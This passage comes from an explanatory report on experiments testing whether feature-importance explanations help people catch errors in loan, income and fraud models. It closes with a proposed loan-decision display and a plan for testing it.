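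Of the participants who saw all the data, 67 percent could name the most important feature and 46 percent could correctly describe the algorithm's role in the decision. In the groups that were told each feature's importance, the share who could name the most important feature was 16 to 18 points higher, but the share who could describe the algorithm's role was 1 to 12 points lower. These groups were also more confident, even though their judgments were worse. The share who felt confident about challenging a wrong decision was 4 to 6 points above the all-data group's 72 percent, and the share who thought they had enough information was 12 to 16 points above its 62 percent. A lender that surveyed its customers would therefore have concluded that the feature lists worked better.

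### Data scientists and fraud analysts

Earlier studies had found similar problems among professionals. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a technology company a model that predicted high incomes from census records. Some examined it with SHAP charts, and others with charts from an additive model. The researchers had planted faults in the data, for instance by changing the age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, which made predictions spike at that age. Only four participants questioned the spike. Another said the explanation "clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems the study covered, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

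Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least influential features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds considered the model ready. Only 5.6 percent could accurately describe the score axis on the chart for a single case, and more than half didn't understand it at all. People with more experience read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about deployment.

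Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested whether explanations improve decisions. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases that a deployed model had found hard to classify. They worked first with the purchase data alone, then also with the model's score, and finally also with a list of the six largest feature contributions to that score. The lists came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, another method for tree models. Half of the purchases were fraudulent, so guessing would have been about 50 percent accurate.

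| What the analysts saw | Purchases | Accuracy | Share of fraud caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62% | 36% | 60 seconds |
| Data and score | 200 | 51% | 25% | 45 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 59% | 27% | 50 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 57% | 26% | 43 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 60% | 31% | 46 seconds |

The score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and the explanations seemed to restore some of the accuracy. But that improvement was not statistically significant, and the initial drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08. Some of the extra speed could have come from practice, because the analysts always started with the data alone. They rated TreeInterpreter most favorably, although they were slightly less accurate with it than with the other two methods.

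A follow-up with the same analysts, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), came closer to their real work. The researchers kept the actual fraud rate of 15 percent, used 500 purchases per condition and let analysts refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague. They measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned, rather than accuracy. A mistake on a $1,000 purchase therefore counted 100 times as much as one on a $10 purchase. They also showed analysts some random and irrelevant explanations, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of seeing any explanation.

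The later study found no evidence that the explanations added value. It presents this as a sharp break with the earlier study by Jesus and colleagues, whose accuracy gain it describes as significant. But Jesus and colleagues had reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Each study had only three analysts, so neither can show how other reviewers would perform.

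### Errors in the explanation and bias in the model

In two experiments from 2026, researchers controlled the flaws in the explanation or the model. For *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify line charts. Highlights marked the part of each chart that supposedly determined the AI's decision. Their overlap with the part that actually determined it was 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, depending on the participant's group. Participants practiced on 20 charts with feedback, then made 20 predictions without it.

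People predicted less accurately when the highlights had 70 percent overlap than when they had 100, but no worse at 55 percent than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted well misdescribed the pattern the AI was using. A small gain on a deletion test may therefore make no difference to a reviewer, though overlap on a chart is only loosely comparable to errors in a list of loan features. Participants' own ratings tracked their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, so asking reviewers whether they understand an explanation may be least informative when the explanation is faulty.

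In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested whether people notice discrimination. Their model predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7 percent of the time, slightly less often than a model that predicted a pass for everyone. The 83 participants each reviewed eight candidates. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. Another group also saw accuracy figures, and another saw all of this plus profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's grades and other scores.

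The extra information was accurate but irrelevant to whether the model was fair. People who saw all of it agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for the others. They also trusted the model more than the group with the least information did. In that group, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, the highest share of any group. The groups were small, and their ratings of gender bias and overall ethics did not differ significantly. The displays left out feature contributions, and a faithful ranking would have listed race and gender as the only features that mattered. The experiment is therefore evidence against adding irrelevant detail to an explanation, but not evidence against rankings.

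### What a short list implies about the rest

A list of two or four features also affects what a reader believes about the features it omits. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models an algorithm that picks a few features of each case to show to a human decision-maker. A naive reader considers only the values shown, X_I, and fills in the rest from what is usual for cases with those values, so their belief about the whole case X is P(X | X_I). A sophisticated reader also considers why the algorithm chose those features, so their belief is P(X | X_I, σ(X) = I), where σ is the selection rule and I is the set it selected.

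Suppose a reviewer knows the invented loan formula and sees a list of an applicant's top two contributions, a short history and high utilization. If 20 percent of applicants have a past delinquency and, independently, 20 percent have recent inquiries, a naive reviewer will estimate a 36 percent chance that the applicant has at least one of these problems and that the lender declined her. A sophisticated reviewer knows that either problem would have ranked above the two listed, so the applicant must have neither, which gives her a score of −2.4 and an approval. But if the lender lists history and utilization for every applicant, the reviewer learns nothing about the other features from the list, and 36 percent is correct. The reviewer can't tell which inference is right unless the lender states how it chooses the features to list.

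Adding a feature to the list can also mislead a naive reader. Suppose a recent job change adds 1 to the score, large savings subtract 1, and each applies to 10 percent of applicants. For an applicant with both, the effects cancel out. A reader who sees neither feature listed correctly expects a net effect of zero. A reader who sees only the job change still assumes the average effect of savings, which is −0.1, and so expects 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

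Guo and Spiess show that a selection rule designed for sophisticated readers can perform arbitrarily badly for naive ones, and that finding the best such rule is computationally hard. They recommend designing for naive readers. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes, choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut the loss by more than half compared with showing the same features for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 features other than price. However, the setup implies that the algorithm had access to the price when it chose the features, whereas a lender doesn't know who will default. Guo and Spiess also assume that the algorithm's designer and the reader want the same thing, which a lender and a declined applicant may not.

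### Why the findings differ

Differences in the task explain much of the disagreement. An applicant can check a listed debt against her own records, so a short list helps her find false data. But to find a flaw in the logic, she has to think about facts the list omits. The display also matters. Kaur and colleagues found that people read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts.

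Expertise explains less of the difference in results than task or display does. People with machine learning experience were more cautious, but experienced fraud analysts gained no measurable benefit from explanations. A reviewer may need to understand both how feature contributions work and what fraud looks like, which are separate skills. This account is tentative because none of these studies varied task, display and expertise together.

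Better understanding doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which how well people predicted a model's output did not indicate how much explanations helped them with a real task. A lender that wants explanations to improve decisions therefore has to measure their effect on decisions.

### What to show beside a ranking

A reviewer should see the whole file, including the features the model did not use, before seeing the ranking. Participants in the FCA experiment found flawed logic most often when they had all the data, and the fraud analysts were most accurate when they saw only the data. Writing down a provisional judgment before seeing the ranking might also keep a reviewer from checking only that the model followed its own rule.

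Above the ranking for the declined loan applicant, the display could then show her score of −0.2, the threshold of −1.7 and the margin of 1.5 between them, with a note that the list includes every feature in the model.

| Feature | Contribution compared with an applicant who has no problems | Contribution compared with an approved applicant who has a short history and inquiries | Score if only this feature were corrected | Decision after correction |
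|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.4 | decline |
| Inquiries | 1.0 | 0 | −1.2 | decline |
| History | 0.8 | 0 | −1.8 | approve |
| Utilization | 0.8 | 1.6 | −1.8 | approve |

The two contribution columns are labeled with their references and show that the leading reason depends on which reference is used. If the program had estimated the contributions from samples, each would also need a margin of error, and features too close to separate should appear as tied. The last two columns show the reviewer that the top-ranked feature is not necessarily the one that would reverse the decision.

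An applicant needs less than a reviewer. Her letter could give the recorded value beside each reason, such as "one late payment, March 2025", because false data is the error she can most easily find. It could also explain how to see the rest of her data and state that she may question the lender's reasoning as well as its facts.

None of these experiments tested such a display, and a lender should test it before relying on it. The lender could plant false data and flawed rules in some files, leave others sound, and compare how often readers of each version catch the faults and how often they challenge sound decisions. If a new display raised the share of faults caught from 59 to 71 percent, the lender would need about 240 readers per version, each judging one faulty file, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. The FCA planned for 2,215 participants per group to detect a five-point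 difference from a baseline of 50 percent, using a stricter statistical standard because it was making several comparisons.
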